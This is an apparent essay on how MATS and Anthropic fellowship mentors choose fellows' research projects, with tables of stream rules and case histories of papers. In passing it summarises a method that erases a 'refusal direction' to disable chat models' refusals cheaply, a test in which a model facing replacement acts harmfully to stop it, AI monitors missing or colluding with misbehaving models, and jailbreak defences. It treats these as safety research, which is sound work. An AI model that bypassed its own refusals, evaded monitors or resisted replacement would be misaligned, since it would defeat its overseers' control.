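It is less clear who chooses the topic of that final paper. MATS's *Neel Nanda* page describes his research interests but gives no rule for selecting projects. Nanda says he helps fellows choose a good problem and know when to abandon one. He and the pair probably choose the topic together, with his opinion carrying a lot of weight.

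Nanda's fellows still get more practice at choosing problems than most. By the start of the research phase they have picked one for the application and probably another for the sprint, while a fellow in Anthropic's stream may not have picked any when the pitch session begins. If they choose poorly, they lose a few days or weeks instead of the whole fellowship, which fits Nanda's advice that beginners should practise on small projects.

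However, he judges each choice and rejects about three quarters of the people in the exploration phase. A pair that mainly wants to get in has good reason to choose a topic he likes. Pairs must also stay within interpretability, one branch of safety research, so someone with Lena's question would have to adapt it or apply elsewhere.

Topics chosen in the sprint can lead to papers even when the people who worked on them don't advance to the research phase. In the summer 2025 cohort, Nanda helped 8 to 10 people who didn't advance write papers based on their sprint projects, and five found another MATS mentor. Conmy also interviews people from the sprint whom Nanda can't take on.

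### OpenAI

OpenAI's stream has a tentative list of 18 mentors, and its description says more about the research subjects than about how they are chosen. According to MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team*, most fellows will work closely with one or two mentors on something that fits those mentors' ongoing research. The example projects come from the mentors' current work and range from overseeing coding agents to conceptual work on the concentration of power.

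MATS gives no procedure for selecting projects in this stream and doesn't mention pitches by fellows. It tells applicants that a concrete overlap with one or two mentors' interests counts for more than broad interest in safety. Much of the choice of research questions may therefore happen at admission.

"Most fellows" allows for exceptions, and a fellow could suggest an original question within a mentor's line of research. But the default gives fellows less choice than Anthropic's pitch session, where they can at least hear proposals from a dozen or more people before committing.

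### Streams outside the labs

Many mentors outside the labs don't give fellows much more choice than the labs do, so the labs' rules aren't necessarily a sign of corporate control. For example, Redwood Research, which studies AI control, assigns projects by default, though it is open to pitches.

Some mentors go further and set the direction before fellows arrive. Asymmetric Security, which responds to real cyberattacks, has fellows build tests of defensive skill from its incident data but leaves the tactics to them. This makes sense because the data are the main attraction and aren't publicly available. The mentors of a stream on the science of scheming also set the high-level direction.

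In another stream, on monitors that judge a model only from its visible behaviour, everyone works on the same project. According to MATS, the mentor gives fellows a lot of freedom in daily decisions and hopes that after a few weeks they will understand the project better than he does and have a clear idea of where it should go next. Fellows could therefore end up choosing the follow-up question even if they had no say in the original one.

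Theory streams tend to settle the topic by discussion. Abram Demski works on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goal-directed systems are and when people could justifiably trust them. He talks with each fellow about the state of his research and the fellow's interests, and aims to agree on a topic by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), mentor and fellow decide together, and MATS says they consider both the fellow's preferences and ARC's research goals. Most fellows there work on several projects, so the first choice matters less. At Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to AI safety, mentors suggest several options.

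Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher profiled in MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, refuses to tell fellows which direction to take because, in his experience, people do better research when the direction itself motivates them. Mentors' better judgement is a reason to assign projects, but a well-chosen question may produce little if the fellow finds it dull. Sharkey still wants projects to draw on a particular method for taking neural networks apart, so he and the fellow look for a direction they agree on within limits he has set.

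The arrangements that give fellows the most freedom are mostly in newer areas. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which works on AI itself and on helping society cope with it, starts by asking fellows for their interests and, if they have any, one or two proposals. Mentor and fellow then spend a week or two revising the ideas and may also try small experiments.

In the biosecurity track, which is new in autumn 2026, the streams that MATS describes follow three different rules. In a stream on physical defences against engineered pathogens, mentors provide a short list of projects and discuss it with fellows. A mentor who works on mathematical models of pandemics also provides a list, but will discuss fellows' own proposals. A third mentor, who applies AI to biosecurity, lets fellows choose a project within or near the stream's themes, including ideas the mentor hasn't considered, as long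 as the mentor agrees that it is useful and viable.

This last mentor offers strategic advice and says that debugging code isn't part of the job. Phuong, by contrast, expects to be less helpful on projects she didn't propose. Regardless of who employs them, mentors who mainly advise on strategy can probably supervise a wider range of ideas than those who help design experiments.

### Comparing the rules

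The arrangements below cover seven groups of lab mentors and 14 streams led by people outside the labs. "Not stated" means the published description gives no rule, though there may be an informal arrangement.

| Mentors | Stream or program | Who proposes | May fellows pitch? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Anthropic stream, MATS | Mentors and fellows | Yes | Organisers match fellows to projects using their preferences |
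| Lab | Anthropic Fellows Program | Mentors | Not stated | Fellow, in collaboration with mentor |
| Lab | DeepMind joint stream | Mentors | Earlier descriptions discourage it; the newest doesn't mention it | Organisers allocate projects using fellows' rankings |
| Lab | Mary Phuong, DeepMind | Mentor, about five projects | Yes | Fellow; mentor must find an outside idea promising |
| Lab | Arthur Conmy, DeepMind | Mentor and fellow discuss ideas | Not stated | Not stated |
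| Lab | Neel Nanda, DeepMind | Applicants, in the early stages | Early stages only; not stated for the research phase | Not stated for the research phase |
| Lab | OpenAI stream | Mentors, from ongoing research | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outside | Redwood Research | Mentors | Yes | Mentors, by default |
| Outside | Asymmetric Security; science of scheming; black-box monitoring | Mentors | Not stated | Mentors set the direction |
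| Outside | ARC; Abram Demski | Mentor and fellow discuss ideas | Not stated | Mentor and fellow |
| Outside | Lee Sharkey | Mentor and fellow discuss ideas | Not stated | Mentor and fellow, by consensus |
| Outside | Timaeus; physical biodefence | Mentors | Not stated | Fellow, from the mentors' options |
| Outside | Pandemic modelling | Mentor | Yes | Mentor and fellow |
| Outside | AI for biosecurity | Fellow, within or near the mentor's themes | Yes | Fellow, with mentor's agreement |
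| Outside | FLF | Fellow and mentor | Yes | Mentor and fellow |
| Outside | AI Futures Project; AI welfare | Mentor and fellow discuss ideas | Not stated | Not stated |

Two of the seven lab arrangements explicitly accept fellows' pitches, the same proportion as the outside streams, where four of 14 do. A looser count would also include Nanda's early stages among the labs, and Sharkey, Demski and the AI welfare mentor among the outside streams, because those three ask about fellows' interests or look for people with ideas. The count would then be three of seven for the labs and seven of 14 for the outside streams, still a small difference.

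Three streams outside the labs have the strictest rules and set the research direction themselves. OpenAI's stream may do much the same, but most lab mentors give fellows a list of options or some choice of problem. No lab mentor offers as open a choice as FLF or the AI for biosecurity stream.

These counts treat every stream as equal, although Anthropic's has many mentors and some others have only one. The 21 arrangements also cover only part of what MATS offers, and mentors revise them between cohorts. Even so, the published rules are little evidence that lab mentors restrict fellows unusually tightly. If these mentors draw newcomers towards their employers' questions, they more likely do so through the projects they propose than through rules against fellows proposing others.

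### The option to apply with one's own proposal

MATS used to let people apply with their own research proposal instead of applying under a mentor. In 2022, it warned that this route would probably be more selective, but was willing to accept outstanding applicants. The option lasted about three years, and MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* still listed it for the winter 2026 cohort, whose applications closed in October 2025.

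The questions and answers for summer and autumn 2026 didn't mention a route for projects that no mentor's agenda covers. For the winter 2027 cohort, the process on MATS's application page runs entirely through tracks and streams. Some streams may ask applicants for a longer research proposal, but this helps a mentor judge whether to admit them to an existing stream and doesn't create a place for projects outside the mentors' agendas.

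MATS doesn't seem to have explained the change. One possible reason is that summer 2026 was the first cohort whose applications were reviewed centrally. Before that, each stream reviewed its own. In the last step of the new process, streams rank the applicants they want, so an applicant whose idea belonged to no stream would have nobody to rank them unless MATS made a special arrangement.

How much fellows lost depends on how many people had used the option, which MATS doesn't appear to have published either. The option was reserved for outstanding applicants, so it could never have been the usual route for newcomers, but it was the clearest way to get MATS's support for a question no mentor had proposed. It also let applicants find out whether they had that support before committing a summer. Now a fellow with such a question has to join a stream first and raise it afterwards. MATS promises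 independence in its new residency, but only to experienced researchers.

### Which streams applicants get into

Applicants have no separate route for their own proposals, so they influence their topic mainly by choosing streams. The most detailed figures on how well that works come from a set of 31 analyses of MATS admissions, which appears to include *Where do MATS alumni go?* The overview, *MATS fellow selection*, is dated 10 May 2026 and lists no author.

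Whoever produced the document had access to internal application records and mentors' evaluations, and made recommendations for the autumn 2026 admissions process. They probably worked at or for MATS, though MATS may not have endorsed the conclusions. Notes about bugs and a "project memory" suggest that an AI coding assistant did some of the work. The document's simple counts deserve more trust than its elaborate statistical models, but even the counts need care. The number of applicants who reached the last stage is given as about 600 in one place and 1,059 in a separate analysis, probably because the smaller figure covers only the empirical track.

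*Stream–applicant matching* counts the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026 by where they had ranked the stream they joined:

| Rank of the stream joined | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 37% |
| Second | 21 | 19% |
| Third | 5 | 5% |
| Fourth or lower | 24 | 22% |
| Not on their list, or no list | 18 | 17% |

The last group makes the result look slightly worse than it was, because many of those 18 people had submitted no preferences. Most fellows joined a stream they had listed, and of these 90, 44% got their first choice and 73% got one of their top three.

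But a stream can contain very different projects. Someone who ranked the megastream first to study model welfare but spent the summer on adversarial robustness would count as a perfect match. Applicants may also have ranked a stream higher because they thought they could get in or hoped it would lead to a job, even if another subject interested them more. And the figures leave out everyone who received no offer, including people whose interests fitted no stream.

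Nanda's procedure judges applicants on work they have chosen themselves, which allows a small comparison with judging them on their records. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* follows 14 people who had gone through his training but failed MATS's central review. At least one stream still ranked eight of them (57%), mostly through Nanda's separate process. Being ranked doesn't guarantee a place, and 14 people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that some applicants whose records look weak can do work a mentor values when they choose a problem and work on it.

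Anthropic also influences admissions through a take-home test it designed for applicants to the megastream. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports almost no relationship between the test results of the 87 people who completed it and their MATS central scores, with a correlation of about 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of these applicants had already passed the central review, so their central scores were close together and a relationship would have been hard to detect. The result doesn't show that either measure is useless, but it does mean that the company can select for something different from what MATS selects for.

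### How often mentors accept a fellow's idea

Neither MATS nor Anthropic appears to publish how many fellows pitch a project or how many mentors say yes, so it is hard to know whether the right to pitch matters much in practice.

After the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that "advancing my particular projects" was among the benefits mentors mentioned most often, along with helping new researchers and advancing AI safety in general. Mentors are mostly volunteering scarce time, and a fellow who works on their agenda helps them more than one with an unrelated idea, even a good one.

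A fellow's experience probably also affects who chooses the question. In 2024 the mentor of a stream described in MATS's *AI Oversight + Control* recommended that most fellows choose from his own concrete projects, but was happy for people who had already led research to propose theirs. Other mentors may follow the same policy without writing it down. If so, a formal right to pitch projects would be much more useful to a fellow who has just finished a doctorate than to an undergraduate.

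Even a count of projects that began with fellows would not show how many of their ideas mentors rejected. Suppose a stream has 20 fellows and two of them work on their own ideas. If only those two pitched, mentors accepted both ideas, and the other 18 fellows either preferred the menu or never tried. If 15 pitched, mentors turned down 13, and the option was close to a formality. The stream would publish the same papers in both cases, so a program that wanted to know whether its rules worked would have to record rejected pitches and ask fellows about the ideas they never mentioned.

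## Where well-known fellowship projects began

The best evidence of who proposed a finished project is what the researchers wrote about how it started, because a stream's rules show only who may propose one. For eight well-known projects, two from MATS and six from the Anthropic Fellows Program, that evidence is incomplete. In the one case with a detailed account, a mentor suggested the original idea and a future MATS fellow made the paper's central discovery. Several others grew out of work the lab was already doing, though it is unclear who suggested them. Among the eight, there is no documented case of a fellow thinking of a question alone and then persuading a mentor to supervise it.

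### What contribution statements can show

Many scientific papers include a contribution statement, a note near the end on what each author did. It is often the best public evidence of a project's origin, because the people involved wrote it and their co-authors could object to it.

But the usual wording, "conceived the project", can leave the origin unclear, because it may mean that someone chose the topic, the method or a particular experiment. Suppose a mentor suggests studying why models flatter their users. A fellow decides to measure flattery by having a model grade the same essay twice, once after the user claims to have written it. A colleague then suggests trying essays with obvious factual errors, and that experiment produces the project's best-known result. All three could honestly say that they conceived the project.

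Many papers have no such statement, and the other signs of credit are less useful for working out whose idea the project was. An asterisk for equal contribution refers to how much work people did. The last place in the author list often goes to the most senior person, whoever had the idea, and "we propose" refers to everyone on the list.

The statement may give the mentor too much credit if the fellow hopes for a job or a reference, or give the fellow too much if the mentor wants to help a newcomer's career. It also leaves out the ideas a group dropped, including any question the fellow originally wanted to study. A dated copy of the original pitch would be better evidence, but programs rarely publish one.

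### A mentor's idea and a fellow's discovery

The best-documented case is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a paper on why chat models refuse harmful requests. The researchers averaged a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) over harmful instructions and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in the space of possible activations. In 13 open chat models, erasing that direction sharply reduced refusals, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, including, in one case, a request to list the benefits of yoga.

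According to the contribution statement, Nina Panickssery first proposed extracting a refusal direction and advised the early work. Oscar Obeso ran the first experiments showing that adding a direction to a model's activations could bypass its refusals. Andy Arditi discovered that removing a single direction was enough to bypass refusals, worked out how to make the change permanent, and led the project. Neel Nanda was the primary supervisor and gave guidance throughout.

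The project also moved between programs. Arditi and Obeso began it in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), another mentored program, with Panickssery as their mentor. Arditi and another co-author, Aaquib Syed, continued it in MATS under Nanda. Someone who looked only at Nanda's stream could reasonably count this as a project that a fellow brought along, but would count it as a mentor's suggestion after tracing it back to SPAR.

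The research question changed during the project, which began as an attempt to understand how refusal works in one model, Llama-2 7B Chat. The final paper makes a claim about 13 models and includes a method for disabling refusal in a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. "Joint idea" is therefore the fairest label. The evidence for it is good, although it all comes from the people involved.

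Arditi and colleagues presented their result as proof that such a direction exists, not as a careful study of how best to find it, which left room for further work. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions for 11 sets of refusals, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that are too vague. Steering a model with any of these directions still produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

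### Projects that grew out of the lab's own work

The open-source circuit-tracing tools have the clearest link to a mentor's earlier research. Circuit tracing is an attempt to work out which internal steps led a model to a particular output. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that does this for models with up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski were fellows, and Anthropic names Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as their mentors.

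According to the paper, the algorithm came from Ameisen and his colleagues. The fellows made it practical for other people to use. Their library saves memory by keeping large components on disk until it needs them. It can also find a circuit from a single prompt, whereas older tools required users to build a dataset and choose a measure of performance.

In its call for applications, however, Anthropic says fellows "introduced a new method" for tracing a model's thoughts. The paper is the better source, because its authors had to say whose algorithm they were using. A company describing its fellows' work to applicants has less reason to distinguish inventing a method from implementing it well.

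The method was a mentor's idea, but it is less clear who suggested a public library. That may have been a joint idea. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes Anthropic as open-sourcing its tools with the two fellows, which would fit a decision by the company. But Hanna had already co-written a library for finding a different kind of circuit. In a research proposal for a Google PhD fellowship, Hanna also planned open-source resources for the kind of circuit the new library handles. The proposal is undated, so this interest may have begun before Hanna came to Anthropic or after.

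Petri, the auditing tool, also had predecessors at Anthropic. It uses one AI model to put another through simulated situations and a third to score the transcripts for signs of deception, flattery and other bad behaviour. Anthropic describes Petri as a product of the fellows program and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

The general idea behind Petri existed at Anthropic before the tool's release. Three months earlier, the company's *Alignment Science Blog* published a post about agents that audit models for hidden goals, and the company had used such agents to assess Claude 4. Fellows may have worked on those agents too, but the blog's index doesn't mark which posts are theirs. It is also unclear who proposed turning the agents into a public tool, or how much the fellows changed the design.

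The components of the model spec midtraining project are easier to trace than the idea itself. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Companies usually train models on example conversations that follow the spec, but a model can learn the wrong lesson from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) asked whether it would help to train the model first on artificial documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

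In the main test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to do something harmful to prevent this. With both kinds of training, the rate of harmful behaviour in one model fell from 68% to 5%. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained two models on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One model had first read documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first went on to favour cheaper art and transport, and the second favoured more pro-American political opinions.

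Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers were fellows, and their three co-authors were Anthropic staff, two of whom share credit as advisers. In their blog post about the work, the five use the words "we propose" to describe the method. A year earlier, Anthropic had published work on changing a model's beliefs by training it on artificial documents. The test was a version of one from an earlier project in which, according to Anthropic, fellows had put 16 models into simulated companies. Someone at Anthropic, or a fellow who had read about both projects, could have combined the training method with the test and pitched the result.

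This case also shows why mentors' ideas and fellows' ideas get harder to separate over time. If a mentor pitches a project that builds on an earlier fellow's experiment, part of the question came from that fellow.

The most recent of the eight, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), is about choosing research questions. It tested whether AI models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts. Hasan Baig was a fellow, while Hailey Joren and Joe Benton worked at Anthropic. Benton also co-wrote a study, published in April 2026, of AI agents that do alignment research on their own, so the subject of *TASTE* was close to a mentor's other work.

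The team may have changed its research question during the project, after finding that it couldn't reliably tell good proposals from bad ones. In December 2025 it had a model write 40 research proposals and entered two of them in a real selection round. In a separate exercise, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to compare human-written and machine-written proposals. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result meant little. The published benchmark measures how well models judge proposals, not how well they write them. The three authors don't describe a change of question, and they take joint credit for the study's design.

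### Projects whose origin is unclear

The acknowledgements in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), the second MATS project, show the order of events but not who had the idea. The project aimed to control where in a neural network learning takes place. If everything a network learns about dangerous viruses ends up in one region, developers can delete that region after training.

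The method blocks or weakens the updates that certain data would otherwise make outside a chosen region of the network. In one experiment, the team used it to direct what a model learned from 20 virology-related words, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", to one region. They then deleted that region and retrained the model a little, partly on virology text, to see whether the knowledge would come back. The model's prediction error was still 0.182 higher than before on texts about hazardous biology, but only 0.032 higher on ordinary web text. Most of the difference remained when the team left the 20 words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than its knowledge of those words.

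Four MATS fellows were the core contributors to the gradient routing paper, and Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, was the senior author. In the acknowledgements, Cloud and colleagues write that Edmund Mills had built methods for controlling how a network represents handwritten digits "prior to the invention of gradient routing". Work towards the goal therefore seems to have begun before the method existed, but the remark doesn't show who set the goal, whether Mills's work inspired the method, or which of the authors invented it. They also thank Nanda for feedback and funding, which he could have provided without suggesting the project.

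This project also shows that dates can mislead about where an idea came from. In December 2025, more than a year after the paper appeared, Anthropic published work on confining dangerous knowledge to part of a model so that developers can remove it. If a fellow took up the subject in 2026, it would look like Anthropic's idea, although MATS fellows had published on it first.

Subliminal learning is the most surprising of the eight results, so readers may assume it was discovered by accident. In the best-known experiment, a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though the numbers had no apparent connection to owls. According to Anthropic, misalignment can pass between models in the same way, even after researchers filter the data rigorously, but only if teacher and student share the same base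 model.

Anthropic's summary covers the findings but not how the project started, so calling it an accidental discovery would be a guess. Someone might have noticed an odd preference in a model and tried to explain it, or might have predicted the effect and designed a test. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who doesn't work there, supervised the project jointly, so even if the idea came from a mentor, it may not have come from a lab.

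The origin of persona vectors is also unclear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Given a plain description of the trait, an automated procedure produces two contrasting groups of activations and subtracts the average of one from the average of the other. Researchers can then monitor, strengthen or suppress the trait without retraining the model. Another team later used the procedure to make ten vectors, two for each of the five personality traits in a standard psychological model.

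The basic calculation is the one Arditi and colleagues used for refusal in 2024, which they had taken from earlier work, so both fellows and mentors could have known it before the project began. The project was new in applying the calculation to personality and automating it, but it isn't established who suggested that.

### Sorting the eight cases

In the table, "unknown" means the origin isn't established. Someone involved may well have described it in an interview or post that is easy to miss.

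| Project | Program | Origin | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | SPAR, then MATS | Joint idea | Detailed contribution statement |
| Circuit-tracing tools | Anthropic | Mentor's idea for the method; unknown for the public library | The paper names the source of the algorithm |
| Petri | Anthropic | Unknown, probably close to the lab's earlier work | Dates of earlier projects |
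| Model spec midtraining | Anthropic | Unknown; builds on work by both staff and fellows | Dates and references |
| TASTE | Anthropic | Unknown; close to a mentor's other work | A related paper by the mentor |
| Gradient routing | MATS | Unknown; the goal seems older than the method | One sentence in the acknowledgements |
| Subliminal learning | Anthropic | Unknown | Only the findings are clear |
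| Persona vectors | Anthropic | Unknown | Only the method is clear |

None of the eight projects is classified as purely a fellow's idea or as an accidental discovery, but the origins of six are unknown, so this is weak evidence that such projects are rare. The refusal paper shows that a fellow can contribute the most important idea to a project that a mentor suggested.

Petri, model spec midtraining and TASTE each resemble something Anthropic had done before or was doing at the time, but that is weak evidence that the ideas came from mentors. Anthropic's alignment team has published on so many subjects that almost any fellow's project would resemble one of its posts. The evidence is much stronger for the circuit-tracing project, because its paper names the people whose algorithm the fellows used.

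### Why famous projects are a biased sample

Five of the six Anthropic projects, all except persona vectors, are on the short list of publications in the company's latest call for applications. Anthropic presumably chose them to impress applicants. Projects that the company uses, such as Petri, may also get more publicity than equally good work it has no use for.

Even an unbiased list of successes could mislead. Suppose 90 fellows take up mentors' ideas and 10 pursue their own. If 10% of the mentors' ideas and 20% of the fellows' ideas lead to a famous paper, mentors' ideas will produce nine famous papers and fellows' ideas will produce two. Mentors' ideas would account for 82% of the successes, although the fellows' ideas were twice as likely to succeed.

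The bias could also favour fellows. People may be more likely to repeat a story about a newcomer who overturned an assumption than one about a newcomer who completed an assigned project, because the first is more memorable. Without a record of ordinary projects, we cannot tell which effect is larger.

### Ordinary and abandoned projects

The most useful information about ordinary projects comes from TASTE, a benchmark for which Baig and colleagues collected 93 proposals that mentors had pitched to Anthropic fellows in late 2025 and early 2026. Full-time researchers wrote all of the proposals, which were typically about 700 words long and described a project for one or two people.

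Some of those researchers worked at Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, so lab employees did not write all of the program's project list. Anthropic mentions only its own mentors in its call for applications, however.

The 93 proposals are good evidence that fellows normally start from a question written by someone more senior. They show little about how often fellows suggest their own questions, because the collection contains only pitches to fellows. It also covers only part of the program's research and doesn't show which proposals fellows took up or how much they changed them.

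The proposals also had to compete before fellows saw them. The first round of selection for the January 2026 cohort included the two proposals that Baig's team had secretly taken from an AI model. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other last, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. The team had picked the two from 40, so a typical machine-written proposal might have done worse. Still, since one of them ranked in the middle, a fellow with a good idea and some help could probably write a proposal that mentors would take seriously.

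It is also uncertain how reliable such rankings are. For the benchmark, ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored model-written proposals. Before discussion, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident. The main cause of disagreement was a misread proposal in 17% of cases and different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work, in another 23%. More senior mentors judging human proposals might agree more often. If they don't, luck plays a considerable part in which projects reach the menu.

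Baig and colleagues' instructions to the model suggest what they considered a suitable project. Ideas "must be useful to anthropic", and the model was to avoid anything related to collusion between AI systems. This would have ruled out Lena's question about cooperation between rival companies' agents. However, the instructions were for generating text and were not rules of the fellowship. The exclusions may only have kept the benchmark manageable.

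Published projects that attracted less attention also seldom show who suggested them. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 queries that force a model to choose between two principles, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the specs. Jifan Zhang was a fellow, and the co-authors came from Anthropic and two other organisations. In their summary, they explain what they did but not who suggested it.

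Abandoned projects are even harder to find. Anthropic's alignment team set up its blog partly for early findings that don't justify a full paper, so the blog is less selective than a list of publications. But a fellow whose idea failed in the second week, or whose mentor talked them out of it, would have little to post. Some of the fellows who haven't published are probably still writing, and others may have pursued their own questions without getting results.

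Anthropic could find out much of this without new research. It has the original pitches and knows which fellows took them up, so it could compare each pitch with the finished paper, or with the fellow's last notes if there was no paper. That would show how many projects kept their original question, and whether those that changed it were more likely to fail.

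## Whether lab mentors' proposals follow their employers' plans

Anthropic tells applicants that its fellows work on some of its own "highest priority" safety questions, so its mentors' proposals probably have at least some connection to what the company's safety researchers already care about.

But a mentor can follow the safety team's research plan without serving the company's commercial interests. Evidence that Anthropic's mentors propose topics from Anthropic's list therefore doesn't show that they steer fellows towards work that helps to sell Claude. A mentor who helped to write the list may also only be following their own opinion when they propose a topic from it.

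### Anthropic's published plans

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is the closest thing to a public research plan for fellows. The company's Alignment Science team published it in January 2025, and Anthropic still refers fellowship applicants to it. The team asked its members to describe open problems they thought important, then sorted the answers into five areas: measuring what models can do, measuring how well aligned they are, AI control, adversarial robustness, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Two topics, making models forget dangerous knowledge and preventing harm from groups of interacting AI agents, fitted none of these areas.

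Anthropic offers fellows much the same subjects. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it listed scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and AI control, model internals, AI welfare, and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. The Recommendations cover most of these areas, but not AI welfare. They also cover harm from groups of agents, which Anthropic didn't list for fellows.

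Lena, the hypothetical fellow who wants to know whether rival companies' AI agents might secretly cooperate, would find her subject in the Recommendations. The Recommendations point out that a group of agents can go wrong even if each one is well aligned, and that an AI monitor might collude with the model it is supposed to watch. Evidently, Anthropic's researchers can want the field to study a topic without offering it to fellows.

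Anthropic says its team is not actively working on everything in the Recommendations and lacks the capacity to pursue many of the directions itself. Some of those directions may therefore be both neglected and part of the lab's plan, though such judgements go out of date quickly. For example, the team called the faithfulness of models' written reasoning "important but underexplored" in January 2025 and published its own paper on the subject that April.

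Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is closer to a company plan, with deadlines. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic had five goals in it:

| Goal | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a policy proposal on placing independent evaluators inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Automate the investigation of attacks that misuse its models | 1 January 2027 |
| Keep central records of its AI development and have AI check them for threats | 1 January 2027 |
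| Publish policy options for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 |
| Make a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

The security and monitoring goals require access to the company's own systems, so few of them could become fellowship projects. Fellows can still contribute indirectly, as with SLEIGHT-Bench, a fellows' project that collects transcripts of bad behaviour that AI monitors miss. This should interest a company that wants AI to monitor its internal work.

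Anthropic's roadmap currently has no alignment goal. The company retired the last one in October 2026 while it considers which goals would be most effective, and for now promises only to keep the public version of Claude's constitution, its model spec, up to date. Outsiders therefore can't compare the January 2027 cohort's projects with a current alignment goal. The public roadmap is also redacted. Full-time employees can read the complete version, but fellows aren't employees, so a mentor could propose a project that serves an unpublished goal without the fellow knowing.

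The research on industry sponsorship discussed earlier gives reason to expect that labs would favour finding and fixing faults over questions whose answer might be to stop building models. In its roadmap goal about the pace of AI development, however, Anthropic says that policymakers may need to target the pace directly, because speed itself could become an important risk. So at least one uncomfortable question is part of a lab's plan. None of the fellows' projects that Anthropic advertises deals with this question, though the economics and policy workstream might seem a natural place for one.

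### Nine projects compared with the Recommendations

The comparison covers only the nine projects that Anthropic describes or names in its latest call for applications, because the index of its *Alignment Science Blog* doesn't show which posts are by fellows. The discussion of project origins introduced most of them. Besides SLEIGHT-Bench, the new ones are a study in which AI agents found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain programs, and a "rapid response" method that blocks a whole class of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after seeing a few examples.

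In the table, a project matches if the team asked in the Recommendations for the kind of work the fellows did. It partly matches if the team discussed the subject without asking for that kind of work.

| Project | Closest request in the Recommendations | Match |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Tests of models' ability to do novel research, with human results for comparison | Yes |
| Blockchain attacks | Capability tests that reflect real-world impact | Yes |
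| Petri | Better measures of models' tendency to misbehave | Yes |
| Agentic misalignment (models in simulated companies) | Better measures of models' tendency to misbehave | Yes |
| SLEIGHT-Bench | Better monitoring of one model by another | Yes |
| Rapid response | Defences that adapt to attackers | Yes |
| Model spec midtraining | Studies of how a model's persona affects its behaviour in new situations | Partly |
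| Circuit-tracing tools | Ways to understand a model's thinking, mainly other than circuit tracing | Partly |
| Subliminal learning | None | No |

Six of the nine projects match their mentors' employers' plans, two partly match and one doesn't. A stricter reader might downgrade the blockchain study or Petri, but most of the projects would still fit.

Some projects from elsewhere also match under the same rule, which makes the result less impressive. Gradient routing, the MATS project on confining dangerous knowledge to a removable part of a network, matches the team's request for better ways to make models forget. The refusal paper at least partly matches the section on understanding models' thinking. Google DeepMind researchers supervised both, and both appeared before Anthropic published its Recommendations. If the list fits projects supervised by a competitor's staff about as well as it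 fits Anthropic's own, a match is weak evidence that Anthropic's mentors are following it.

A project can also precede the plan that critics suspect it follows. Anthropic published a post on the rapid response method in November 2024, a month before it announced the fellowship and two months before the Recommendations. Anthropic credits the method to a fellow, who was perhaps an outside collaborator at the time. The Recommendations can't have prompted this project, which may instead have helped to get adaptive defences onto the list.

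Mentors also help write the plans. Joe Benton and Trenton Bricken, who mentor fellows, belong to the Alignment Science team, and Samuel Marks leads part of it. A mentor who wants more research on detecting lies might write an entry about it for the Recommendations, then pitch a project on it a few months later. The project would match the company's plan perfectly, even though the plan hadn't influenced the mentor. Outsiders also influence the Recommendations, whose section on AI control draws heavily on work by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research.

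Fellows' projects may resemble the team's current work more closely than its published Recommendations. Anthropic now describes its alignment researchers as developing methods and data for training Claude and working on its ideal persona. Model spec midtraining and persona vectors both fit this description well, though model spec midtraining only partly matches the Recommendations. Two projects and a broad description aren't much evidence, however. A better test is whether mentors' proposals change when a lab changes its plans, and Google DeepMind provides a case.

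### Google DeepMind's change of direction in interpretability

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, previously its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift over the previous year to "pragmatic interpretability", which starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and uses whatever method works on it.

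The team now tries to tie each project to a task with a measurable result. Researchers who want to recognise deception in future systems, for example, might first see whether they can catch today's models lying about having run a test. They try the simplest methods first, often beginning by reading the model's written reasoning. Projects driven by curiosity are still possible, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working and to drop it if not.

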